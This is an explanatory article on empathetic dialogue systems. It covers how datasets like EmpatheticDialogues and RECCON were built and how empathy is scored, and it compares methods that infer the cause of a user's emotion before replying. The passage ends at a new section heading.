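# Inferring Emotions and Their Causes Before an Empathetic Reply, and What Fails When the Emotion Is Not Stated

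## Empathetic dialogue systems and how their replies are judged

Empathetic response generation is the task of continuing a conversation with a reply that shows understanding of the user's situation and feelings. If the user has just announced a long-awaited promotion, "Will you have to move desks?" stays on topic, but "Congrats! That's great!" also acknowledges the pride behind the news. *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018) gave the task the form that most later work kept. Its language models learn from pairs of a conversation so far, x, and the reply a human listener gave, y. Training adjusts each model to raise p(y | x), the probability it assigns to that reply. The model learns to answer as those listeners did, so its replies depend on who they were and what instructions they had.

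Psychologists distinguish two sides of empathy. Affective empathy is an emotional response to another person's emotion, such as sorrow at a friend's grief. Cognitive empathy is an understanding of the other person's situation and point of view, and it usually takes some deliberate effort. The reply "Oh no, I'm so sorry" is warm but shows no understanding of the situation. "So now you have to wait two months before you can take that job" shows that understanding, though without much warmth.

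Research on empathy in language systems has focused heavily on its emotional side. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing*, classified 48 papers and found that 28 gave either no definition of empathy or a vague one. Nineteen evaluated empathy with a single label or rating that covered only the emotional side, while eight used several items covering both the emotional and cognitive sides. Lahnala and colleagues also borrowed the term empathic accuracy from psychology, where it means how closely an observer's inferences match what the other person thinks and feels. Standard evaluations almost never measure this, because they almost never ask the other person what they thought or felt.

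### The EmpatheticDialogues dataset

Most of these systems were trained on one dataset, EmpatheticDialogues. Rashkin and colleagues built it by hiring 810 US workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker chose one of 32 emotion labels, such as "ashamed" or "proud", and wrote one to three sentences about a time they had felt that way. Two workers then chatted by text. One, the speaker, began by talking about the situation they had described, and the other, the listener, replied without having seen the label or the description. They swapped roles in a second chat.

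The resulting dataset has 24,850 conversations of four to eight turns, averaging 4.31 turns and about 15 words a turn. Rashkin and colleagues steered workers towards the labels that had come up least so that rarer emotions would still be represented. As a result, the labels' shares range only from 1.9% for "faithful" to 5.1% for "surprised". They kept all the conversations about one speaker's situations in the same part of the data so that no test situation appeared in the training data.

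The order of the steps shaped what people wrote. Speakers started with a feeling, recalled an event that had caused it, and wrote the event down before talking to a stranger who knew nothing about it. The obvious way to open the conversation was to describe the event, which left the feeling either named or easy to guess. One speaker with the label "afraid" began, "I've been hearing some strange noises around the house at night." The words that speakers used most often also pair a feeling with a circumstance: "scared" and "night" for "afraid", "alone" and "friends" for "lonely", "mad" and "car" for "furious". Speakers also had only about two turns each, which left little room to hold back the reason. People who write to a chatbot unprompted haven't prepared in this way, and researchers have had to count separately how often they state a cause.

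*A Taxonomy of Empathetic Response Intents in Human Social Conversations* (2020) points out that the listeners were instructed to show empathy, and that almost all the dialogues are empathetic as a result. This makes the dialogues useful as training examples of empathy, but they give a system hardly any examples of messages best answered with plain information, and so little basis for judging whether a message calls for empathy.

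The labels have had little scrutiny for how widely they are used. Rashkin and colleagues checked samples from their busiest workers by hand, but *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation* (2021) notes that no human raters evaluated the finished conversations and that users of the data assume each one matches its situation. In *Empathetic Conversational Systems*, a review of the field, Raamkumar and Yang (2022) found no study that had tested whether the 32 categories were sufficient or redundant. The dataset is still in use, and *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) takes it as one of three base collections for a system that validates users' emotions.

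### Stated feelings, implied feelings and medical facts

Three messages, all invented, mark out what this kind of data covers well and what it covers badly.

- Message A: "I failed my driving test again and I'm so ashamed."
- Message B: "I'm upset."
- Message C: "My creatinine has risen twice since my liver transplant. Should I repeat the test?"

Message A could have come from EmpatheticDialogues. The emotional state is explicit, meaning that the user names it or plainly expresses it, and the user also states the emotion cause, the event that produced the feeling. The word "again" helps too, since a second or third failure is a different experience from a first.

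Message B is just as explicit about the feeling and has no cause at all. A reply can stay general, guess, or ask.

The writer of Message C does not state a feeling. An emotional state that a reader can only infer is implicit. Some implicit states can be inferred safely, and few people would doubt that the speaker who heard noises at night was frightened. Message C is harder to read because its writer may be terrified, or may be a seasoned patient who has asked such questions for years. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, so a repeated rise can be a sign of kidney trouble. There is a case for acknowledging the seriousness of this either way, because the need for empathy is medically grounded, meaning that it follows from the health condition and its possible effects, whatever the wording.

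*Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (Randhawa, Raza and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It lists severe negative emotion, an inferred negative state, and the seriousness of the symptoms as separate cues that a patient's question warrants an emotional response. Recognizing that symptoms are serious takes some medical knowledge. The two annotators, who had no medical background, overlooked this cue in some questions about complications after a liver transplant.

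### Early systems built on emotion labels

The first systems designed for EmpatheticDialogues relied on the emotion label and had no separate step for identifying its cause. In *MoEL*, Lin, Madotto and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder to turn the conversation into a probability p_i for each of the 32 emotions, and gave each emotion its own decoder, or "listener", specialised in replying to it. The system weighted the listeners' outputs V_i by these probabilities and added them to the output V_0 of a listener shared by all emotions, giving V = V_0 + Σ p_i V_i, which a final decoder turned into words. In *MIME*, Majumder, Hong and colleagues (2020) observed that people often mirror the emotion they are responding to, but less purely when it is painful. They split the labels by intuition into 13 positive and 19 negative emotions, built one representation from the user's own group and another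 from the opposite group, and trained a gate to mix them, so that a reply to bad news could include some hope. For message A, both systems would base the reply on an emotion something like "ashamed", and the driving test would affect the reply only through the general encoding of the text. In *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation*, Qian, Zhang and Liu (2023) classify both systems as affective methods, and those that use emotion causes or outside knowledge as cognitive methods.

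### Automatic scores

Emotion accuracy is the share of test conversations in which a system's predicted label matches the one the speaker started from. Random guessing among 32 labels would be right about 3% of the time. MoEL's first choice was right 38% of the time, and its first five choices included the correct label 74% of the time. Lin and colleagues attribute some of the errors to labels that appear in similar contexts, such as "annoyed", "angry" and "furious", and a listener would probably lose little by confusing those. The bigger limitation is that emotion accuracy doesn't measure the quality of the reply, which can be useless even when the system labels message A "ashamed".

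Some researchers evaluate a generated reply by running an emotion classifier on it. *Reasoning before Responding* (Fu, Inoue and colleagues, 2023) does this with a model trained on EmpatheticDialogues. This method can misjudge replies, because a good reply need not express the user's emotion. Lahnala and colleagues cite a finding that empathetic listeners often respond to sadness or anger with a question.

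BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts how many short word sequences in a generated reply also occur in a reference reply, here the one the human listener wrote. This makes some sense for translation, but in conversation many different replies are good, and two of them may share no words. The reference can also be a poor example, and a system that reproduced it would still get a perfect score. In one test conversation, a speaker says that a job they wanted went to someone with more experience, and the human listener answers, "well, at least a candidate that deserved the job got it."

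Published results support this worry. Lin and colleagues compared three systems and found that a plain model with no emotion component had the highest BLEU score (3.02) but the lowest empathy rating from human judges (3.32 out of 5). MoEL had the lowest BLEU score (2.90) and the highest empathy rating (3.44). Qian and colleagues tested ChatGPT with zero, one and five example dialogues in its instructions. It never matched the two-word BLEU score of CASE, a much smaller system from 2022, yet human raters gave ChatGPT 4.64 for empathy and CASE 3.04. MoEL's and MIME's developers both reported BLEU mainly for reference, which seems reasonable given these results.

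BERTScore compares the meanings of words using a language model's internal representations, so it counts "sad" and "unhappy" as close. It still scores a reply by its similarity to a single reference reply.

Distinct-n measures diversity by dividing the number of different n-word sequences in a system's replies by the total number of such sequences. A system that answers everything with "I am sorry to hear that" therefore scores very low. Qian and colleagues report two-word scores of 2.16% for MoEL and 18.29% for ChatGPT with five examples. The measure is good at detecting stock phrases, but it does not assess whether a reply fits the message. Words drawn at random from a dictionary would score high, while a stock phrase may be an adequate reply to message B.

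### Human ratings and preferences

Because the automatic scores are only loosely tied to empathy, most papers also collect human ratings. Rashkin and colleagues had crowdworkers rate each reply from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("very much") on whether it showed understanding of the speaker's feelings, whether it was on topic, and whether its language was clear. Their best small generative model scored 3.25 on understanding, up from 2.31 before training on EmpatheticDialogues. The human listeners' replies scored 4.19.

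Empathy scores from human raters mean little outside the experiment that produced them. MoEL scored 3.44 with Lin and colleagues' raters and 3.71 with Majumder and colleagues' raters. That difference of 0.27 is larger than MIME's 0.16 lead over MoEL.

Rashkin and colleagues put a predicted emotion label in front of the input, so that "I finally got promoted!" became "proud I finally got promoted!" In a system that used the pretrained text model BERT to choose from a stock of existing replies, this raised the empathy rating from 3.71 to 3.93. A topic label from a classifier trained on newsgroup posts raised it to 4.03. The standard error was about 0.1, so the two results are indistinguishable. Since the topic label helped as much as the emotion label, the improvement is hardly evidence of a better grasp of emotion.

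*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how three communication experts, crowdworkers and language models judged the same 200 conversations under four rating schemes, one of them the EmpatheticDialogues questions. It measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the EmpatheticDialogues empathy question, kappa was 0.51 to 0.62 between pairs of experts, 0.35 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.15 between the experts and the crowdworkers. Gemini's median agreement with the experts across all the questions was higher, at 0.60, so the empathy question's wording is probably part of the problem. Crowdworkers gave higher ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions.

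All these scores measure perceived empathy, or how empathetic a reply seems to whoever rates it, and the raters are usually bystanders. One of Kumar and colleagues' four datasets also included ratings from the people who had asked for support. The crowd agreed more closely with those people than the experts did on six of the nine questions, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people seeking support were both being polite, which would produce agreement without any shared insight. That may be so, but the experts' low agreement with the people seeking support is still a reason not to assume that the experts are right and the crowd is wrong.

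In a pairwise preference test, often called an A/B test, raters see two replies to the same conversation and choose the better one or declare a tie. This avoids the problem of a drifting rating scale. MIME won 38.8% of its comparisons with MoEL, lost 28.3% and tied the rest. The method is sensitive to small differences, but it doesn't measure how good a reply is in absolute terms, so a reply can win because the other one was very bad. A win may also owe more to fluency or detail than to empathy, unless raters judge each quality separately, as they did for Qian and colleagues and for Fu and colleagues.

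### EPITOME's three scores

A single empathy rating cannot separate a warm reply from an understanding one. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a framework developed with clinical psychologists that divides empathy into three parts and scores each as 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). Emotional reactions express warmth, compassion or concern. Interpretations communicate an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences. Explorations are attempts to find out about feelings and experiences that the person has not mentioned. The paper illustrates the levels with possible replies to someone who writes that they are about to have an anxiety attack.

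| Score | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

Eight crowdworkers, trained by phone and with feedback on practice posts, scored about 10,000 pairs of posts and responses from the support network TalkLife and from Reddit. Sharma and colleagues then trained classifiers on the scores. Other researchers now run such classifiers on generated replies, so in practice EPITOME is an automatic measure that can be applied to thousands of outputs.

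The three scores are not equally dependable. In Kumar and colleagues' study, experts agreed well on explorations (median kappa 0.76), where a rater mostly has to notice a question, but poorly on interpretations (0.29). The experts had little or no training in the scheme, so careful coders could probably agree more. The low agreement on interpretations still matters because that score is the closest to cognitive empathy, and it is where one would hope working out a feeling's cause would help.

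The classifiers can also overlook context. In *Empathy Identification Systems are not Accurately Accounting for Context*, Lee, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2023) built a simple scorer that checks whether a reply resembles a small set of empathetic examples, without using the message the reply answers. It performed about as well as earlier systems on the standard benchmarks. When Lee and colleagues wrote new contexts that changed what a reply meant, existing systems still labelled it empathetic. A high automatic score may therefore show only that a reply contains the usual phrases.

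EPITOME also measures expressed empathy, meaning what a reply's words convey. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this may differ from what the person seeking support perceives. EPITOME's rules come from mental health support, where a reply that gives only advice or only facts counts as having no empathy. An accurate, carefully worded answer to message C that explains when to repeat the test and which results should prompt a call to the transplant team would score zero on all three scales.

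## The case for finding the cause of an emotion before replying

An emotion label gives a system very little to reply to. EmpatheticDialogues has nearly 780 conversations per label, and a reply chosen from the label alone has to suit all of them. The conversations labeled "ashamed" might be about a failed test, a forgotten birthday or a lie to a friend. "I'm sorry you feel that way" would suit any of these, so no user could tell from it that their message had affected the reply.

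Knowing the cause of an emotion gives the listener something specific to respond to. *Improving Empathetic Response Generation by Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a speaker who is lonely because all her friends live in a different country. She is thinking of joining a group for local mothers, and the human listener answers that she could meet friends there, and maybe her children could too. The listener could not have given that reply knowing only that she was lonely.

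Knowing the cause also helps a system choose which of the things a user mentioned to respond to. *Perspective-taking and Pragmatics for Generating Empathetic Responses Focused on Emotion Causes* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2021) gives the example of someone saying with a joyful face, "I got a gift from a friend last vacation!" The question "How was your vacation?" is on topic, but it may sound uninterested because the joy comes from the gift and the friend.

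The part of the system that writes the reply already reads the whole conversation, including any words that state the cause, so finding the cause first adds no information about the user. The case for doing so must be that systems reply better when something directs them to the right words. The obvious test is to run the same system with and without the cause. Raamkumar and Yang concluded from their review that studies using emotion causes, outside knowledge or affect matching had obtained significantly better results, but a new system usually differs from its rivals in several ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of finding the cause.

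### How annotators and models find a cause

The main dataset for this task, RECCON, comes from *Recognizing Emotion Cause in Conversations* (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2020). It contains 1,106 dialogues from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English conversations, and 16 much longer ones from IEMOCAP, a collection of acted scenes. The paper distinguishes emotion evidence, the words that show a feeling, from emotion cause, the words that give the reason for it. In message A, "I'm so ashamed" is the evidence and "I failed my driving test again" is the cause. The cause can also be in another person's turn, as when one person says "Germany won the match!" and another shows happiness by answering "That's great!"

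Each utterance already had an emotion label. Two annotators, both computer science students with some training in the task, marked the stretches of text that were enough to explain the emotion, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement on which utterances contained a cause was good, with a kappa of 0.79. About 46% of the emotional utterances had more than one cause. Poria and colleagues also sorted the utterances by where the cause was.

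| Where the cause lies | Share of emotional utterances |
|---|---|
| In the utterance itself | 43% |
| In something the other person said or felt | 31% |
| In the speaker's own earlier turns, often as a lasting mood | 10% |
| In both people's earlier turns | 11% |
| Nowhere in the conversation so far (latent) | 5% |

When a caller to a technical helpline says "My computer! Oh man ...", the cause of the emotion is latent. The computer is presumably broken, but the caller never says so. In such cases the annotators wrote down the cause they assumed. Sometimes the speaker states the cause in a later turn, as when a terrified speaker eventually explains that someone is stalking her. Poria and colleagues did not count these later statements as causes, because a live system can't read later turns. They also left the latent cases out of their experiments. A model that learns from the remaining data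 is not trained on messages like B, where the user states a feeling and the right answer is that the text contains no cause.

Poria and colleagues set up automatic cause detection as a reading-comprehension test. The model receives the conversation so far, the emotional utterance with its correct label, and a candidate utterance that may contain the cause. It scores each position in the text as a possible start and a possible end of the answer, and predicts the highest-scoring span. If the candidate utterance contains no cause, the correct answer is an empty string.

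Exact match counts a prediction as right only if it is identical to the annotators' span, while F1 gives credit for overlap. If P is the share of predicted words that are correct, and R is the share of correct words that the model found, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Suppose the annotators marked "failed my driving test again" and the model returned "failed my driving test". P is 1, R is 4/5 and F1 is 0.89, even though the model missed the important word "again".

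The best model, SpanBERT, found the exact span for 35% of the causes in the DailyDialog test set, with an F1 of 60%. On the IEMOCAP conversations, which were not in its training data, it found 22% exactly, with an F1 of 38%. When the cause was in the emotional utterance itself, as it is in message A, F1 on DailyDialog rose to 72%. With these scores, a reply could often be based on the wrong cause, and in real use the emotion label might be wrong too.

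Models can also take a shortcut. A simpler version of the task only requires picking out the utterances that contain a cause, and RoBERTa Large, another pretrained text model, apparently learned to spot a change of subject instead. Its F1, averaged over causal and non-causal utterances, was 95% when the non-causal ones came from other conversations, but fell to 32% when the same model had to reject utterances from the same conversation.

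Later work added commonsense knowledge to help models connect an emotion to its cause when the wording doesn't make the link clear. *Neutral Utterances are Also Causes* (2022) and *Knowledge-Bridged Causal Interaction Network for Causal Emotion Entailment* (2022) both take this approach, and the reply generator CFEG also combines causes with commonsense knowledge.

### Directing attention to the cause

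Gao and colleagues were the first to use detected emotion causes in generating empathetic replies. EmpatheticDialogues has no cause labels, so they used a detector trained on RECCON to find the utterances that contained a cause. The detector was right 89% of the time on 100 hand-labelled dialogues. They then labelled every word in a causal utterance 1 and every other word 0.

Their system has two parts. An emotion reasoner reads the conversation and predicts the emotion label and, for each word, the probability that it belongs to the cause. A response generator then writes the reply one word at a time. Like most modern text generators it relies on attention, a set of weights that fix how much each input word counts towards the next word of the reply. Gao and colleagues added a layer in which every input word i also has a gate, g_i:

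a_i = g_i exp(q·h_i) / Σ_j g_j exp(q·h_j)

Here h_i represents the input word and q the state of the reply so far, so q·h_i is large when the word is relevant to what comes next. A hard gate is either 0 or 1, and a soft gate is the predicted probability. If an input had only two words, equally relevant, with soft gates of 0.9 and 0.3, they would get 75% and 25% of the attention. If a hard gate is wrongly set to 0 for a word that is part of the cause, that word gets no attention in this layer. That may be why raters slightly preferred the soft version, choosing it in 33% of comparisons and the hard version in 29%.

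Gao and colleagues compared the system with four others, including MoEL and MIME. Five annotators gave the soft version 3.24 out of 5 for empathy and the best rival 2.49. They did not rate a version without the cause component, so that component may not account for all of this large lead.

In the automatic evaluation, removing the cause component lowered emotion accuracy from 42.4% to 38.5%, a drop much larger than the variation between training runs. BLEU fell from 1.77 to 1.68, which is not clearly more than that variation. When Gao and colleagues marked emotional words instead of cause words, accuracy was 40.7%, so marking emotional words alone gave more than half of the improvement in accuracy.

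The labels were also coarse. Message A is a single utterance, so the detector would mark all of its words or none of them. When every gate is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary attention, and the system has no guidance about which part of the message matters.

### Finding cause words without cause labels

Kim and colleagues wanted individual words, and wanted them without paying anyone to mark causes for training. They drew on the idea that people understand others by imagining themselves in the same situation. Their emotion estimator is a pretrained text model, BART, which they trained to write the situation descriptions in EmpatheticDialogues when given only the emotion label. It therefore gives P(C | E), the probability of a text C given an emotion E. Bayes' rule turns this around:

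P(E | C) ∝ P(C | E) P(E)

They treat all 32 emotions as equally likely beforehand, so the recognized emotion, ê, is simply the one under which the model would most readily have written the user's words. The same reasoning works for a single word w that follows the words b:

P(ê | w) ≈ P(w | ê, b) P(ê) / Σ_e P(w | e, b) P(e)

The sum covers ê and the two least likely emotions. In an invented example for message A, the word "failed" has a probability of 0.02 after "I" in a story about shame and 0.001 in a story about either of the two unlikely emotions. Its score is 0.02/0.022, or about 0.91. The word "my" is about equally likely in all three stories, so it scores about 0.33. The five highest-scoring words become the cause words.

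To test the estimator, Kim and colleagues built an evaluation set called EmoCause. Three crowdworkers marked the cause words in each situation description, and only words that all three chose counted. The estimator's top five words included 68% of them, compared with 49% for random guessing and 95% for a human. Random guessing scored that high because the descriptions are short. For the top word alone, the figures were 17%, 11% and 41%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that only the person who chose the emotion label could mark its true cause, so even perfect recall would show only agreement with the crowdworkers.

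Kim and colleagues then steer the reply towards those words using the Rational Speech Acts framework, which comes from research on how people use context to communicate. The framework models a speaker who chooses words by considering what a listener would take them to refer to. Here the speaker is the dialogue model, and the listener is a calculation of which of three messages the reply seems to answer: the real one, c, or one of two distractors in which the estimator has replaced the cause words. For example, "I was sick from the flu" might become "I was laughing from the relief".

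Let u be a possible next word and r the reply so far. S0 is the unmodified dialogue model, and p(c) is the probability that the listener currently gives to the real message. Then

L0(c | r, u) = S0(u | c, r)^β p(c) / Σ_c′ S0(u | c′, r)^β p(c′)

S1(u | c, r) ∝ L0(c | r, u)^α S0(u | c, r)

L0 is the listener's updated probability for the real message, which becomes p(c) for the next word. S1 is the steered model, and α and β control the strength of the steering. Suppose α and β are both 1 and the listener starts by assigning equal probability to the three candidate messages. If the word "that" has a probability of 0.20 whichever message the reply answers, L0 is 1/3. If "retake" has a probability of 0.05 for the real message but only 0.01 for each of the two distractors, L0 is 0.05/0.07, or 0.71. Steering therefore reduces the ratio of the probability of "that" to that of "retake" from four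 to one to slightly below two to one. The method doesn't require retraining the dialogue model or making it copy a cause word.

Kim and colleagues applied the method to three existing systems, among them MIME and the general chatbot Blender. As a control, they also tested it with unrelated messages as the distractors. Blender's average EPITOME exploration score, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 0.28 unmodified, 0.37 with unrelated distractors and 0.38 with cause-based ones. Its interpretation scores were 0.22, 0.21 and 0.26, respectively. Nearly all the improvement in exploration therefore came from making replies more specific in general. The improvement in interpretation was small, but it depended on the cause words, and interpretation is the score that a cause ought to improve.

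Human raters also favoured the steered replies over the unmodified model's, though only slightly for Blender, whose empathy score rose from 2.91 to 3.00 on a four-point scale. When Kim and colleagues compared the cause-based replies directly with the control, they asked only which replies better reflected the cause words.

Their results also support the complaint about labels. Training Blender with an emotion label added to its input slightly raised its exploration score but lowered its interpretation score. The same change lowered both scores for another model, DodecaTransformer.

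### Moving from the user's cause to the reply's

*Empathetic Response Generation via Emotion Cause Transition Graph* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) criticizes earlier systems for mainly repeating causes from the conversation, whereas human listeners often move on from those causes to related ideas. The paper's system, ECTG, learns these moves from human replies.

The method first trains a SpanBERT model on hand-annotated cause spans from EmpatheticDialogues, then uses it to find such spans throughout the dataset. A keyword extractor reduces each span to a few words, which become the nodes of a graph. Links run from keywords in the user's latest turn to keywords in the listener's reply. The method drops unhelpful links using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For a new conversation, the system looks up the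 user's cause words in the graph, selects up to five linked words, and gives them to the reply generator, which can copy them.

One speaker, labelled "nostalgic", had recently had a good phone conversation with an ex-girlfriend, which reminded the speaker of their past together. The graph links "girlfriend" to "love" and "together", and ECTG replied, "I hope it turns out well for you two can still be together." The reply is ungrammatical, but it addresses this speaker's situation. It also assumes that the speaker wants to get back together, which the speaker didn't say.

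Crowdworkers gave ECTG 3.78 out of 5 for empathy. The older empathetic systems scored 3.13 or less, but DialoGPT, a general dialogue model with no cause step, scored 3.70. ECTG's lead over DialoGPT was larger for coherence, at 4.13 to 3.89. When Qian and colleagues built the graph from all keywords, not just those in a cause, BLEU fell from 5.47 to 3.04. This suggests the cause spans helped ECTG choose words, though this version had no human ratings.

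The same raters gave Gao and colleagues' soft-gate system 2.96, below MIME's 3.13, although it had beaten MIME by 3.24 to 2.39 in Gao and colleagues' own study. This reversal is a good reason to give less weight to wins over rival systems than to comparisons between versions of one system.

### Asking a large language model for the cause

Large language models can state a cause in their own words, so newer methods no longer depend on marking a span of text. In *MvP-ECR* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues proposed having a model reason about each conversation in three ways. It can start from the user's main emotion and look back for the cause, start from the most important event and infer the emotion, or summarize the whole situation and then reduce the summary to a short statement of what happened and how the person feels. They worry that adding other kinds of knowledge distracts a model from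 the cause. For example, if a student fails an exam after weeks of late nights, commonsense knowledge about sleep and meals may lead the model to give advice on study habits, when the student is upset about failing while others pass easily.

The result of each line of reasoning is a quadruple, (e, c, u_emo, u_cause). It contains the emotion, the cause, the utterance that best shows the emotion, and the utterance that best supports the cause. He and colleagues then check each inferred statement against a description of the user's situation that comes with the dataset. The check has three levels:

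- Word: the average word vectors of the two texts are similar enough, as measured by the cosine of the angle between them.
- Sentence: vectors for the whole texts, from a model called Sentence-BERT, are similar enough.
- Meaning: a language-inference model judges that the statement follows from the situation.

A statement passes if it meets any of these conditions. The system merges the three lines of reasoning and keeps the most consistent quadruples.

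He and colleagues tested this on ESConv, a dataset of emotional-support conversations. With GPT-4o and no worked examples in the prompt, emotion accuracy rose from 54% to 63%, and the share of statements that passed the check rose from 78% to 92%. The accuracy gain is more convincing, because the same check both selects the quadruples and scores them, so a higher pass rate is expected. The check is also lenient. When GPT-4o reasoned from emotion to cause, 84% of statements passed overall but only 28% passed the meaning test. The check also needs a description of the situation, which would usually be unavailable outside a dataset.

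He and colleagues also trained versions of the open model LLaMA-3.1-8B to write replies, allowing a fairly direct comparison of causes with labels. Three judges rated empathy at 3.2 out of 5 for the version trained with emotion labels and 4.4 for the version that used emotion-to-cause reasoning. The full method, with all three lines of reasoning, scored 4.0, although it did better on automatic measures such as word diversity. These ratings are the best support in these studies for adding a cause to a label, but they give no reason to think that three lines of reasoning produce more empathy than one.

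### Writing conversations from their causes

Annotators who add causes to a finished conversation have to guess what its writers had in mind. To avoid this problem, He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *ECC*, start with the cause and write the conversation from it. Five of the six researchers who developed MvP-ECR had worked on this earlier project.

The dialogues start from pairs of events and reactions in ATOMIC, a collection of commonsense inferences about everyday events. One pair links "PersonX pays attention to the paint" with "motivated". GPT-3.5 sorts the reactions into ten emotions, turns each pair into a short scene, and writes a dialogue based on the scene. GPT-4o then marks the sentence that best expresses the emotion and the one that best expresses the cause. Filtering left 2,398 of the 3,000 dialogues. Three evaluators rated the overall quality of a sample of 100 at 4.6 out of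 5 on average.

This makes the labels cheaper and more consistent, but it also makes the conversations unusually clear, because each one is meant to express a known emotion with a known cause. In the painting example, the friend asks what is so exciting about painting, and the painter explains fully. People who are upset often explain less, and these dialogues give a model few training examples of users who leave out the reason.

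He and colleagues used the dataset to train CAER, a reply model based on the small LLaMA-3.2-3B. Removing the emotion labels raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the reference text, from 9.82 to 9.96, while removing the cause labels raised it to 10.35. The share of distinct two-word sequences in the model's replies fell from 41% to 38% without emotion labels and to 31% without cause labels. The cause labels were clearly more useful than the emotion labels, though these measures concern wording and not empathy.

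Three trained judges also compared CAER with other systems on 50 exchanges from RECCON. They preferred it to GPT-4o for empathy 81% of the time and to the original human replies 77% of the time. The people in RECCON were having ordinary conversations and had not been told to be empathetic, so the comparison with human replies is weaker evidence of CAER's empathy than it might seem. The judges also found CAER more natural than GPT-4o in 97% of comparisons. A gap that wide suggests that length or style affected the empathy judgements as well.

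### Using causes in a counselling system

Deng, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CogEmp*, built a Chinese-language counselling system around the same idea. They follow a counselling model in which exploring a client's feelings comes before insight and action. An emotion classifier first labels the user's recent messages. The system then looks for the words that most affect the classifier's output, masking the others to do so.

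Let v(S) be the output for the recognized emotion when the classifier can see only the words in the set S. The effect that belongs to a group of words T as a whole, after subtracting the effects of its smaller parts, is its Harsanyi dividend, a quantity from game theory:

Δ(T) = Σ_{U⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|U|} v(U)

For two words, a and b, the dividend is v(a, b) − v(a) − v(b) + v(∅), where ∅ means that every word is masked. The dividend is positive if, for example, "failed" and "again" together push the classifier towards shame more than their separate effects combined. The number of possible groups doubles with each extra word, so the system first finds the sentence with the largest dividend and then the best clause within it.

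This measures a cause of the classifier's output, which may not be the cause of the user's emotion. In message A, "I'm so ashamed" would probably move the classifier more than the clause about the test, and nothing in the formula rules it out, so the method could return what RECCON calls the evidence rather than the cause. The selected clauses still seem to be a useful hint. On 1,306 samples, question answering that used them found an acceptable cause 81% of the time, compared with 74% for question answering from the text alone.

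CogEmp then uses the emotion and cause to retrieve a similar counselling case, and takes a topic and a counselling strategy from it. It puts the emotion, cause, topic and strategy into a prompt for the language model DeepSeek-V3. In one example, the user is sad because they failed a high school entrance exam, the topic is emotional stress, and the strategy is humanistic therapy.

Twenty-four people who chatted with the system rated its empathy 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.54 for the best of four earlier counselling models. A stronger language model could explain some of that difference, so Deng and colleagues also added their modules to the older models on which those counselling models were based. ChatGLM, for example, scored 2.23 for empathy without the modules and 2.97 with them, with a language model as the judge. SoulChat, a counselling model trained from ChatGLM, scored 2.90.

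Finding the cause seems to contribute much less. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, the language-model judge rated empathy at 3.31 without any of the additions and 3.83 for the full system. The score was 3.78 with the topic, strategy and detailed prompt but without emotion and cause recognition. These ratings are open to doubt, because the judge ranked PsyChat first among the four rivals for empathy, while the human users ranked it last.

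### Message A from cause to reply

Message A is a good case for these methods because the user states both the feeling and the reason. Following the emotion-to-cause route in MvP-ECR, a system would identify the user as the person affected, choose "ashamed", and write a statement such as "The speaker failed a driving test again. The speaker feels ashamed." The message is a single utterance, so it serves as the evidence for both the emotion and the cause:

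(ashamed, failed a driving test again, message A, message A)

A reply based only on the emotion label might be "I'm sorry, that's a horrible feeling." One that also uses the cause might be "Failing again after getting your hopes up sounds really discouraging. Did it go wrong at the same point as last time?" The second reply responds to the repeated failure and gives the user something to answer. It also includes a guess, since the user never mentioned getting their hopes up. MvP-ECR checks the quadruple against the conversation, but a careful system would also check the reply against the quadruple.

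### Repeating a cause and understanding it

A reply can mention the right cause without showing much understanding of it. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user describes being "a big believer in listening to your gut", and the steered system replies that it is a big believer in intuition too. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a speaker is happy to be expecting a boy in about three months, and the hard-gate system responds to the mention of the boy with "he must be a good boy!" Kim and colleagues also report how many cause words appear in each reply, but a reply that merely repeated the user's words would score well on that measure.

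Even a correct account of the cause may not improve the reply. He et al. show a conversation with a woman whose boyfriend had cheated on her with a friend. Their system reasoned from emotion to cause and correctly inferred that she was angry and had cut off both people because they betrayed her, but it replied, "That's good. Is there anything else I can help you with?"

Supporters of cause reasoning can answer that repetition is a fault of particular systems. When another user told Kim and colleagues' system that criminals had shot their neighbours and run into the woods, it replied, "Oh my god, that is horrible! Did they get caught?" The question repeats none of the cause words the system had identified, yet it only makes sense in response to those events. ECTG's graph is meant to lead directly from a cause to something new. Repetition also has some value, because it shows users what the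 system has taken from their message and lets them correct it.

This answers the complaint about echoing, but a cause span still leaves out why the event produced that particular emotion. Poria and colleagues acknowledge this gap and leave it to future work. In one of their examples, a speaker is happy because the other person has agreed to hold a house party. The marked text identifies the party, but explaining the happiness also requires knowing that the speaker wanted to go. The writer of message A might be ashamed because everyone at work knew about the test, or because their parents had paid for the lessons. A system would have to ask about these reasons or infer something the user has not said before it could respond to either.

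## The case for adding commonsense inferences about what the user has not said

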